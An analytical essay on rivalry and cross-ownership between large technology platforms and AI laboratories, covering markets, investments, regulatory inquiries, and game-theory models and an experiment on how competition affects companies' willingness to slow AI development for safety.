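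Suppose two laboratories each have customers who spend $100m in total, $60m directly with the laboratory and $40m through a cloud company (the numbers are again invented). If one laboratory counts everything, it reports $100m, while the other reports $60m if it leaves out sales through cloud partners. The first looks two-thirds larger, although the two are the same size.

If customers then switch from buying directly to buying through the cloud, the second laboratory's reported revenue falls even though it has lost no customers. Adding a laboratory's sales to a platform's cloud revenue could also count the same payment twice. The figures are more useful for following one company over time, as long as it doesn't change its method.

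### Search, assistants, advertising and shopping

Google's share of the search engine market leaves out chatbots, so search revenue is a better guide to whether its search business is shrinking. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said search revenue grew 17 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2025 (*Q4 earnings call*), 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 (*Q1 2026 earnings call*) and 17 per cent in the second (*Q2 2026 earnings call*). In the third quarter it grew 12 per cent.

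Google's search business still grew by 12 per cent, and one slower quarter is not enough to establish a trend. Pichai also said that the number of searches was rising, including commercial ones, but he gave no figures. We can't tell from this growth how much faster search would have grown without ChatGPT, but it is hard to argue that chatbots had taken much of Google's search revenue by autumn 2026.

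Google's Gemini app has reached a billion users, though in March 2025 it handled only about a ninth as many daily queries as ChatGPT. Someone whose phone came with Gemini may count as a user and still ask ChatGPT everything important. A large user count therefore shows how widely an assistant has spread, but not how much it competes with other assistants, which depends on whether people would use them less because of it.

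Advertising is the core business of both Alphabet and Meta, so adverts in chatbots threaten both. Stratechery argued that the threat to Google was greater, because AI can also help Meta choose posts and produce adverts. The risk to Meta is that people will spend time with chatbots instead of in its apps. YouTube's advertising revenue grew by 13 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and by about 9 per cent in the third, but competition from TikTok or Instagram could explain that slowdown as well as anything OpenAI did.

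There is even less evidence on shopping. Amazon's revenue outside the cloud grew by roughly 6 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but this includes advertising and subscriptions as well as the shop's sales. Stratechery suggested in 2025 that AI recommendations could either help Amazon sell more or send shoppers to smaller sites. An assistant that sends shoppers to Amazon complements the shop, but it may replace the adverts Amazon would otherwise have shown them.

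### Apple and OpenAI in court

OpenAI hasn't sold a device yet, but it is already fighting Apple over devices. The two companies started as partners, announcing in 2024 that Apple would build ChatGPT into its devices. In 2025 Stratechery advised Apple to deepen that partnership, but warned that OpenAI would come into conflict with any company that wanted to own the customer relationship.

In May 2025 OpenAI bought io, a hardware start-up co-founded by Apple's former design chief Jony Ive, for about $6.5bn. On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, io and two former Apple employees, accusing them of a coordinated scheme to take its confidential information (Law360, *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*). Apple alleges that OpenAI asked job candidates still working at Apple to bring parts to their interviews. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. At a hearing on 14 October the judge said he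 was "highly likely" to side with Apple on an injunction, and OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed information (The Straits Times, *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*).

In counterclaims filed on 27 November, OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing its secrets in turn and of pressing suppliers not to work with it. OpenAI says that pressure from Apple led one supplier to move its OpenAI work to the night shift, which raised OpenAI's costs (Erik Larson, *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*). OpenAI is also challenging contracts that stop former Apple employees from recruiting their old colleagues for a year. Neither company has proved its claims of theft. The trial starts on 19 July 2027 (*Apple vs OpenAI*, 2026).

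Apple's lawsuit is fairly weak evidence of rivalry, because a company would sue over stolen designs no matter who took them. The claims about suppliers would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI proved them, because Apple would then have worked to delay a product that wasn't yet on sale. That would be rivalry before the companies' products overlapped.

Competition for engineers is easier to establish. OpenAI says that 400 Apple employees have joined it. That is a real change from when Apple and other technology companies had a pact not to recruit each other's employees, although an AI laboratory caused it rather than another platform.

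OpenAI's first hardware product will probably be a smart speaker without a screen, priced above $300 and planned for 2027. Apple already sells a speaker, and in October it introduced HomeView, a home device with a seven-inch display. Hardly anyone will give up an iPhone for a speaker, so OpenAI's device will compete with only a small part of Apple's business unless people start using it for things they now do on their phones.

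### A verdict for each market

| Market | Has AI increased the overlap? | How strong is the rivalry? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes. Google now sells chips for use outside its own data centres, and Nvidia's largest customers make their own. | Probably growing, but while supply is short there is little evidence that Nvidia has lost sales. |
| Cloud | Yes, by making an old shared market much larger. | Strong in building capacity and weak on price. |
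| Models | Yes, more than anywhere else. | Very strong in development. How readily customers switch is unclear, and the platforms' closest rivals are often laboratories. |
| Search and assistants | Yes, because chatbots answer questions that people used to type into search engines. | Strong enough to change Google's products, but search revenue is still growing. |
| Advertising | A little, through adverts in chatbots. | Alphabet and Meta compete for people's time, but there is little sign yet that AI has moved advertisers' money. |
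| Shopping | A little, through purchases in chatbots. | Too early to judge. |
| Devices | Not much yet. | Apple and OpenAI compete for engineers and perhaps for suppliers, but not yet for buyers. |

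## Rivals that supply and own one another

Apple competes with Google in phones and app stores, and it now also depends on Google for AI. In January 2026 the two companies jointly announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple will base its next models, including those behind Siri, on Google's Gemini. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple planned to pay about $1bn a year, far less than the roughly $20bn that Google paid Apple for search traffic in 2022. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes the deal as Apple's alternative to spending hundreds of billions on a model much like everyone else's.

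The agreement makes Gemini partly a complement to the iPhone. When Google improves the model, Apple's phones get better too, so a better Gemini is less of a reason to buy an Android phone. The agreement also makes Apple less of a competitor in models, at least for now.

### Who owns what

The ties between platforms and AI laboratories involve far more money. For several years the sides looked fairly clear, with Microsoft backing OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backing Anthropic. The Indian business newspaper Mint reported that on 18 November 2025 Nvidia pledged up to $10bn to Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5bn, and that Anthropic promised to spend $30bn on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Nvidia and Microsoft were both large investors in OpenAI.

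Amazon moved in the other direction in February 2026, when it committed $50bn to OpenAI. Siegler (2026) writes in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* that $15bn was due at once and the rest depended on conditions. Amazon had paid the full amount by the end of July, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. At the same time, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other chip companies bought $26.0bn of its shares privately at the public price, Anthropic (2026) announced. These are the latest stakes that the companies have disclosed or journalists have reported:

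| Shareholder | Laboratory | Stake | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6% | November 2026 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% | November 2026 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 24% | September 2026 |
| Amazon | OpenAI | about 5% | July 2026 |

At the offering price, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $161bn and Google's about $147bn, according to Anthropic's final prospectus, as cited in Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026). Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was about 27 per cent in October 2025 and has shrunk since. That stake would still be worth around $300bn at the $1.25trn valuation reported in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

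So Amazon owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with each other and with Amazon's own models.

### What a stake does to incentives

A cross-holding is a stake that one company owns in another that competes with it. If a company owns a share s of a rival, it has a reason to maximise

own profit + s × the rival's profit

Suppose a platform could launch a product that would earn it $100m and reduce the value of a laboratory by $400m. A platform with no stake in the laboratory would launch it. A platform with a 15 per cent stake would lose $60m on its shares but still gain $40m overall, so it would also launch. With a 30 per cent stake, it would lose $120m on its shares, leaving it $20m worse off, so it would cancel the product.

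The break-even stake is the owner's gain divided by the rival's loss, or 25 per cent in this example. With 24 per cent of OpenAI, Microsoft would have a net gain of only $4m. With 14.6 per cent of Anthropic, Amazon would have about $42m, but its stake probably understates its interest in Anthropic. Amazon also holds notes that it could exchange for more shares, though a cap on its shareholding prevents the exchange. Full conversion would raise its stake to 23.6 per cent. If the value of the notes follows Anthropic's share price, Amazon already has much of the incentive that the larger stake would give it.

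The example depends on the rival losing four times what the owner gains. But if customers move from one company to the other and pay the same price for a product that costs the same to supply, the owner gains about what the rival loses, and no minority stake would stop the launch. The rival loses more than the owner gains when the new product is cheap or free, because customers keep most of the difference. Cross-holdings should therefore discourage price cuts and giveaways more than they discourage ordinary product launches.

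Amazon is almost giving Ergo away, since anyone can download it. It released Ergo twelve days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so its stake in Anthropic didn't prevent the launch. The stake may still have affected when Amazon released Ergo or what it charges to run it, but outsiders can't tell.

A stake in a laboratory gives only the owner a reason to compete less hard. Anthropic has no comparable stake in Google, so it loses nothing as a shareholder when it takes a customer from Gemini. Mutual forbearance, by contrast, requires both companies to fear retaliation. The formula also assumes that the people running a platform's AI business care about the platform's investments. The head of a model team may have been told to beat Claude, regardless of the effect on the value of the parent company's shares in Anthropic.

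The gains on these stakes are large enough for chief executives to notice. Amazon booked $62.9bn of gains on private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) put the gain on Anthropic at $16.8bn in the first quarter alone. But Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* estimates that the Anthropic stakes made up only about 5 per cent of Amazon's market value and 4 per cent of Alphabet's. If Google thought it needed a new product to protect search, a loss on its Anthropic shares would hardly stop it from launching one.

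### Earning money from a competitor's growth

Cloud companies also earn money by supplying laboratories. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10bn in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that this was more than Microsoft made from either Xbox or search and advertising. OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing power and gives it a share of revenue, reportedly 20 per cent, under a capped agreement that runs to 2030. In October 2025 OpenAI promised to buy another $250bn of Azure services. Microsoft also sells Copilot and its own models to many of the businesses that OpenAI sells to.

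Anthropic has committed at least $121.3bn to Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110bn to Amazon over ten years. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, it has also agreed to pay up to $120.5bn to SpaceXAI, whose Grok models compete with Claude.

The platforms also resell the laboratories' models. Claude is available through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, according to an Anthropic statement republished by GIC, a Singaporean fund that invests in Anthropic. Sales through cloud marketplaces brought in 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, and the cloud companies keep a fee on each sale.

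This income could restrain a platform more than its shares do. In the example of the platform with a 15 per cent stake, the new product might also lead the laboratory to buy $200m less computing from the platform. If the platform would have made 35 cents on each dollar of those sales, it would lose $70m as a supplier as well as $60m as a shareholder. The launch looked profitable when we counted only the shares, but it would leave the platform $30m worse off.

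Two features of the market in late 2026 weaken this effect. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon the minimum payments whether or not it uses the computing power, so they could take some of its customers without losing that money. While computing power is scarce, a cloud company can also sell other customers whatever Anthropic doesn't want. Supply income should matter more once computing power is no longer scarce or the contracts come up for renewal.

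A supplier can also harm a customer it competes with. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies might favour their own models in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing power. The cloud companies can also see Anthropic's prices and terms on their own marketplaces, which would help them undercut it. Like the risk lists Petit used, the warning is evidence only that the platforms could do these things.

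### Laboratories and the software companies that depend on them

The laboratories also compete with their own customers. Cursor, a coding application built largely on Anthropic's models, was one of Anthropic's best customers. In February 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Code, which competes directly with Cursor. A year later Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, and shares fell in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell software in those fields.

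Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to build a competing product or service. Google's and OpenAI's terms are narrower and mention only competing models. Brookings gives three occasions on which Anthropic cut off access to its models:

- In 2025 it cut off Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was about to buy.
- In August 2025 it cut off OpenAI, which it said had used Claude in testing GPT-5 before release.
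- In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which was using Claude through Cursor.

In the OpenAI case, the company had been comparing the two companies' models on safety as well as on coding and writing. A rule that protects a product can therefore make it harder for one developer to check the safety of another's model.

A coding company that loses access to Claude can switch to OpenAI's or Google's models, which Brookings considers equally capable, or to a cheap open-weight model from China. Being cut off therefore does limited harm unless all the laboratories exclude the same company. If they did, American law would offer it little help, since even a monopolist may often refuse to deal with a competitor. Brookings favours a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers but doesn't expect Congress to pass one.

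### What the competition authorities found

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. A year later the commission's staff reported, in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, that the platforms had received large stakes in the laboratories and rights to a share of their revenue. The platforms also had varying rights to be consulted, to exercise some control or to limit the laboratories' dealings with others. The laboratories had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

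The staff's main worries were that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, could make it expensive for a laboratory to change cloud providers, and gave the platforms technical and commercial information that others couldn't get. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same three partnerships under merger law. It can investigate a deal only if one company has gained at least "material influence" over another and the businesses involved are large enough in Britain. In September 2024 it dropped the Amazon and Anthropic case because the partnership did not meet the size tests. That November it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not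 since gained control of it, so there was no new merger to investigate.

The authority never decided whether the partnerships harmed competition, although people sometimes describe these decisions as clearances. A large investor can change its own behaviour, as in the calculation above, even if it has no influence over the company it invests in. Merger law that requires influence as a first step will miss that effect.

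Neither inquiry made a company sell a stake or cancel a contract, and the ties have since grown. Some of the staff's worries have become less pressing because OpenAI can now use other clouds and Anthropic buys from several suppliers. But a ten-year minimum commitment makes it harder to leave a cloud provider, and the platforms see more of Anthropic's business now that they handle 44 per cent of its sales. Khan said in November 2026 that the stakes created the kind of deep conflicts regulators had worried about.

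### Do the platforms win whichever laboratory leads?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that they can bet on AI with little risk because "the house always wins". Every laboratory needs computing power, so Amazon, Microsoft and Google get paid no matter which laboratory has the best model. If computing power stays scarce, these three companies control the supply. If models become more efficient, each customer costs less to serve and demand grows. Siegler similarly sees the platforms' investments as hedges against the failure of their own models.

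But the same money may have kept more competitors in business. A laboratory has to spend billions on training before it has anything to sell. Before Anthropic's public offering, Amazon had invested about $18bn in it and Google about $23bn. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total Anthropic had raised by October 2026 at $141bn, so the two platforms had provided roughly 29 per cent. Without them, Anthropic might have found other investors, but it would probably have grown more slowly.

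Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that at the end of 2025 Anthropic received 40 per cent of businesses' spending on AI models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Those three shares alone give a concentration index of 2,770. If Anthropic had never existed and its share had been divided among the other suppliers in proportion to theirs, OpenAI would have had 45 per cent and Google 35 per cent, and the index would have been above 3,250. This is only a thought experiment, but it suggests that Google helped to fund a competitor that then outsold it.

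Both readings can be right, because customers can have more models to choose from while the same few companies collect much of the money for running them. The readings conflict over what a platform would do to a laboratory that seriously threatened its core business. If the AI Now Institute is right about the platforms' power, we might expect them to hold back money or computing power from such a laboratory. So far Google has done the opposite with Anthropic, whose Claude competes with Gemini, buying about $10bn more of Anthropic's shares in November. Anthropic also received about $91.6bn from the public offering, so it needs the platforms' investment much less than it did, though it still needs their data centres.

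### What the ties mean for safety

The platforms have almost no votes at Anthropic, so they have little power as shareholders to make it more careful. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners mainly hold shares without votes, while the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A trust of people with no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. This arrangement also protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to be less careful.

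Supply contracts give companies more room to require safety measures. A cloud company could refuse to sell a model until it had passed certain tests, or offer extra computing power only to laboratories with particular safeguards. But all three large clouds sell Claude, so if only one withheld it, the main effect would be to send customers to the other two. Apple has some power as a buyer and could ask Google for safety tests before putting a new Gemini model on its phones.

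A platform loses money if its partner slows down, which gives it a reason not to ask for a delay. If OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were 20 per cent lower for a quarter, Microsoft would lose $2bn of revenue, or about 2 per cent of its total, and its stake in OpenAI would probably fall in value as well.

Anthropic would bear more of the cost of a slowdown because it has agreed to minimum payments. It would still have to pay Google and Amazon, but would have less revenue to do so. From December 2026 it expects to pay SpaceXAI alone about $3.1bn a month, or $9.3bn a quarter, compared with revenue of $16.8bn in the third quarter. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800bn. It could still afford to pause for some time, since by his count it had $131bn on hand even before the public offering, and it could keep selling existing models while delaying a new one. But it made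 these commitments in expectation of growth that a long slowdown might prevent.

Cross-holdings slightly reduce what the platforms lose by waiting. If Google delayed a model and $100m of profit went to Anthropic, Google's stake would entitle it to about $13m of that. It would get nothing back if the customers went to OpenAI. Anthropic would get nothing back if it waited and its customers went to Gemini, so it has more to lose by waiting alone than Google does. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

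## What models and an experiment say rivalry does to safety

Researchers have built several game-theory models of companies that, like Anthropic, may be unwilling to slow down alone. In these models, each company does what is best for itself given what it expects the others to do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the simplest argument that rivalry harms safety.

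### Trading safety for speed

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

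A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Enmity, e, measures how much each team dislikes another's win. With e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and with e = 1 another team's win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, since the team gets 1 rather than 1 − e whenever the winning AI works. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races it has added x to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

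s = μ / (e × n)

If that comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 choose s = 0.5, so half their races end in disaster. The formulas for all three levels of information, again with μ = 1, give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
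| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity and more teams increase the danger in every column. Giving teams more information about capabilities usually increases it too, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that knows the second team is close drops precautions to stay ahead. When enmity is low, though, the danger is lower if teams know everyone's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

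Adding teams can also reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than haste (say μ = 6, with e = 0.5), the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is rarely weak.

In this model, overlap between the platforms would increase the danger in two ways. A competitor's success hurts a company more if both sell to the same customers, which raises e, and each platform that starts building frontier models adds to n. But the model covers a single race, in which teams choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other. The lead among real AI models has been changing hands about every seven weeks, which gives companies plenty of chances to respond.

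*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides a budget between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total budget is split among more companies, they spend more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

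The effect of a platform entering the race is harder to judge because the platform brings its own money. Bigger budgets can make AGI safer when there are few competitors, because companies spend part of the extra money on safety, but above a critical market size they make it more dangerous.

Above that size, companies also race when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a disaster would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well try to win. But if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors do best by slowing down too.

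### What makes cooperation pay

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all writing from OpenAI, asked what would persuade companies in such a race to cooperate. They use "cooperate" to mean continuing to invest an acceptable amount in safety, which companies can do while still competing in everything else.

Suppose a company faces these payoffs (the numbers are invented):

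| | The other company cooperates | The other company doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| This company cooperates | 10 | 2 |
| This company doesn't | 12 | 5 |

If p is the chance that the other company cooperates, cooperating is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) and not cooperating is worth 12p + 5(1 − p). The second is larger for every p, so neither company cooperates, and each gets 5 when both would have got 10 by cooperating.

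Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely. Companies can trust each other more (a higher p), gain more from cooperating together (the 10), lose less by cooperating alone (the 2), gain less by exploiting the other's caution (the 12), or suffer more when nobody cooperates (the 5). If fines or lost customers reduce the 12 to 8, cooperating is the better choice whenever p is above 0.6. If cooperating alone is also worth 4 instead of 2, p only has to exceed one third.

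Close rivalry changes several of these numbers. It raises the 12 and lowers the 2, because customers leave the cautious company more readily, and both changes discourage cooperation. It may also encourage cooperation by lowering the 5, since close rivals spend more money when they race each other. Askell and colleagues expect close competitors to find cooperation harder overall, but their framework doesn't show how large each effect is.

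They do give an example of companies cooperating on safety with some success. The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and spreads good practice. People generally rate it above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, possibly because the institute has an agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor it and impose penalties.

### When racing and pacing are each stable

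In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that care only about profit and can watch and respond to each other. The economists ask when these companies would slow down without a government making them.

At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past progress, so a company that pauses keeps the capability it already has. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, which neither company can change. Pacing means advancing at speed g to keep capability level with safety.

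In Fudenberg and Koh's model, there is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the level of safety. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and it permanently ends both companies' profits. The danger may grow as capability moves further ahead of safety. They summarise this danger as an effective hazard λ, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as profitable as it is under the actual risk.

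A company's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers it at rate β:

profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

They assume that α is larger than β, so both companies earn more if they advance together. Each company discounts future profits at rate r.

The results rest on two comparisons:

1. Suppose both companies are level with safety and will do the same thing. If they race instead of pacing, each moves faster by 1 − g, and each company's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). In exchange they accept the hazard λ. Pacing together is at least as good for both if λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).
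2. Suppose the rival will race no matter what. A company that slows to speed g gives up (1 − g)α of growth, because its rival's progress hurts it just as much as before. It also avoids the hazard only while it is the more capable of the two. Racing is the best answer to a rival that always races if λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither company would gain by changing its own strategy alone. Below the first cutoff, racing is an equilibrium but lasting pacing isn't. Above the second, pacing is an equilibrium but permanent racing isn't. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria, so what the companies do depends on what each expects the other to do.

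Fudenberg and Koh give an example from this middle region, with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.9. A company with a small lead can slow down until its rival catches up, but the rival races throughout. Slowing down would earn the leader 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once. The difference is only 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to make the leader race. If the rival were willing to pace after catching up, the same slowdown would lead to permanent safety.

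In this pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while the follower races until it catches up, provided safety isn't too far behind. So a platform with a weak model could keep developing at full speed for a while without breaking the arrangement.

Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing, but the racing equilibrium is still possible even when safety research is almost as fast as racing.

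### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L, during which a new model is invisible to the rival and affects neither profit nor risk. A company that secretly stops pacing can race for a time L before its rival notices. By then the company has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it can keep because its rival can't move faster than full speed.

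Pacing survives in the middle region only if the lag is short enough. Each company paces while everything it sees is consistent with its rival pacing, and races forever once it sees otherwise. With a constant hazard below the second cutoff, their formula for the value of secretly starting to race simplifies to

1/k − (1/k − 1/m) × exp(−kL)

where k = r + λ − α + gβ and m = r + λ − α + β. With no lag this equals 1/m, the value of racing together. As the lag grows it approaches 1/k, the value of racing against a rival that never finds out. The longest tolerable lag is the one at which secret racing is worth exactly as much as pacing together, which is 1/(r − g(α − β)).

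If the hazard is at or above the second cutoff, pacing is possible at any lag. Racing together is also an equilibrium at any lag, so openness makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that having outside evaluators work inside each company, which has now been proposed, could shorten the lag.

### Two effects of overlap

Fudenberg and Koh's formulas can show what market overlap might do, although their paper doesn't discuss it. This example uses invented numbers, with a constant hazard of 0.8, r = 3 and g = 0.5. The last column gives the longest lag at which pacing can be sustained.

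| | Cutoffs for λ | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Value of racing unnoticed | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: α = 2, β = 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| β rises to 1.5 | 0.25 and 1 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Both rise by 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| α rises to 2.5 | 0.75 and 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.05 |

In the second row, overlap makes a rival's progress hurt a company more but doesn't change the reward for the company's own progress. Pacing becomes easier because racing together is now worse for both companies, so each has more to lose by starting a race.

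In the third row, overlap also raises the reward for leading. Pacing is worth about 12 per cent more than racing together, as at the start. But racing unnoticed is worth 22 per cent more than pacing, up from about 9 per cent, so the companies have to detect racing almost twice as fast. Racing also remains an equilibrium at higher levels of danger than before.

The third row probably better describes two companies selling close substitutes, because each customer one gains is one the other loses. Google's position in search may be closer to the second row, because better chatbots from other companies threaten its search advertising, while a better Gemini partly takes searches from Google itself. Where a shortage limits sales, as in cloud computing in 2026, overlap may not change α or β much.

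The lags are useful only for comparing the rows. If r = 3 were a discount rate of 15 per cent a year, one unit of time would be 20 years, and a lag of 0.35 would be seven years. A racing company's own progress would then raise its profit by only 10 per cent a year, which is far too low for companies like Anthropic.

The second row seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues. In their model, enmity also measures how much a competitor's success hurts, and more of it always increases the danger. Enmity makes winning more attractive, and because teams in that model choose only once, none can respond to another's recklessness. In the newer model, the rival can respond by racing, and a higher β makes that response hurt more.

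The two models also differ on openness, because they deal with different information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable the others are, and a leader that sees a close competitor cuts its precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies learn what their rivals are doing, which deters cheating. A real disclosure about an unreleased AI system would probably reveal both a company's capabilities and its conduct. It could frighten a rival that had thought it was well ahead, or reassure one that had suspected the company of cheating.

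Trust matters as well as detection. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper, quotes both men and models two companies that can stop but can't restart. Each company suspects that the other may be the kind that never stops.

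When trust is low, the companies always race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can do harm at intermediate levels of trust because it reduces what a company loses by waiting for the other to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again only if detection gets faster still.

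These models leave out much that matters for the platforms. Both have only two identical companies, so they can't show the effect of a one-sided stake like Google's in Anthropic. Companies in the models also can't punish a rival in another market, for example by ending a cloud contract. Being able to do so might make pacing easier. The models also omit commitments like Anthropic's minimum payments for computing power, which would probably make pacing harder because a company with large fixed bills can't be as patient. The companies in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* ignore harm to anyone else, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they cared about it.

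### An experiment with 338 people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and matched them in pairs to play a race game for money. They told each participant to act as a company developing a technology. Their analysis covers 338 people.

In each round both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more at once:

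| Player's choice | Opponent chose Safe | Opponent chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of ending it, so races averaged nine rounds. The leader at the end won a prize of 100, and players tied for the lead shared it. A winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

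The prize made it very attractive to choose Unsafe occasionally. Over nine rounds, a player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who always chose Safe would win 100 instead of 50. Even in the 90 per cent group, that player would have only a 10 per cent chance of losing the prize, compared with 90 per cent for a player who chose Unsafe in all nine rounds.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. People in the 90 per cent group chose Unsafe about as often as those in the 60 per cent group. A separate test of each person's willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. (The researchers added the 10 per cent group later.)

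The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, and the clearest was imitation. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607, p = 0.002). For a player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, that raises the chance to about 65 per cent.

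The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.34, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to 57 per cent. The result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, the coefficients point the other way, with a larger lead linked to slightly more Unsafe choices.

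Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who copy successful strategies. When players copied success readily, the best strategy at the highest risk was to start with Safe and then match the opponent's previous move. At the middle risk, the best strategy was the same except that it started with Unsafe. The simulation matched the experiment best when success hardly affected which strategies spread, so it explains little about why people chose as they did.

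The imitation result fits the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. The result is less useful for judging whether more rivalry makes companies less safe, because every pair competed under the same rules for the same prize. To test that, some pairs would have to compete for a smaller prize or keep most of their earnings when they lost.

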